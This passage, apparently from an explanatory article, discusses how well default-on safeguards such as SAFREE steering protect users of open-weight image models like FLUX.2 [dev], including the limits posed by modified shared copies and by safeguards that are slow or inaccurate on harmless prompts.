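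The same argument applies to steering. Many people who receive an unwanted image didn't ask for one and wouldn't turn off a safeguard that prevents it. SAFREE removed most of the nudity on ordinary prompts, and a safeguard that is on by default could similarly protect against accidents. It could also stop people who would misuse a tool only if doing so took no effort.

The argument is weaker against organised misuse, because one person can alter a model and share the copy with many others. Black Forest Labs therefore also relies on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI to moderate uploads, and it sends takedown requests to services that misuse its models.

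A default safeguard also protects people only if they leave it on. FLUX.2 [dev] works with several software packages, and the developers of each decide what to include. If a safeguard makes image generation 45% slower or interferes with one harmless request in ten, developers have a reason to leave it out and users have a reason to turn it off. The effectiveness of a safeguard for an open-weight model therefore depends partly on its speed and its accuracy on harmless prompts.
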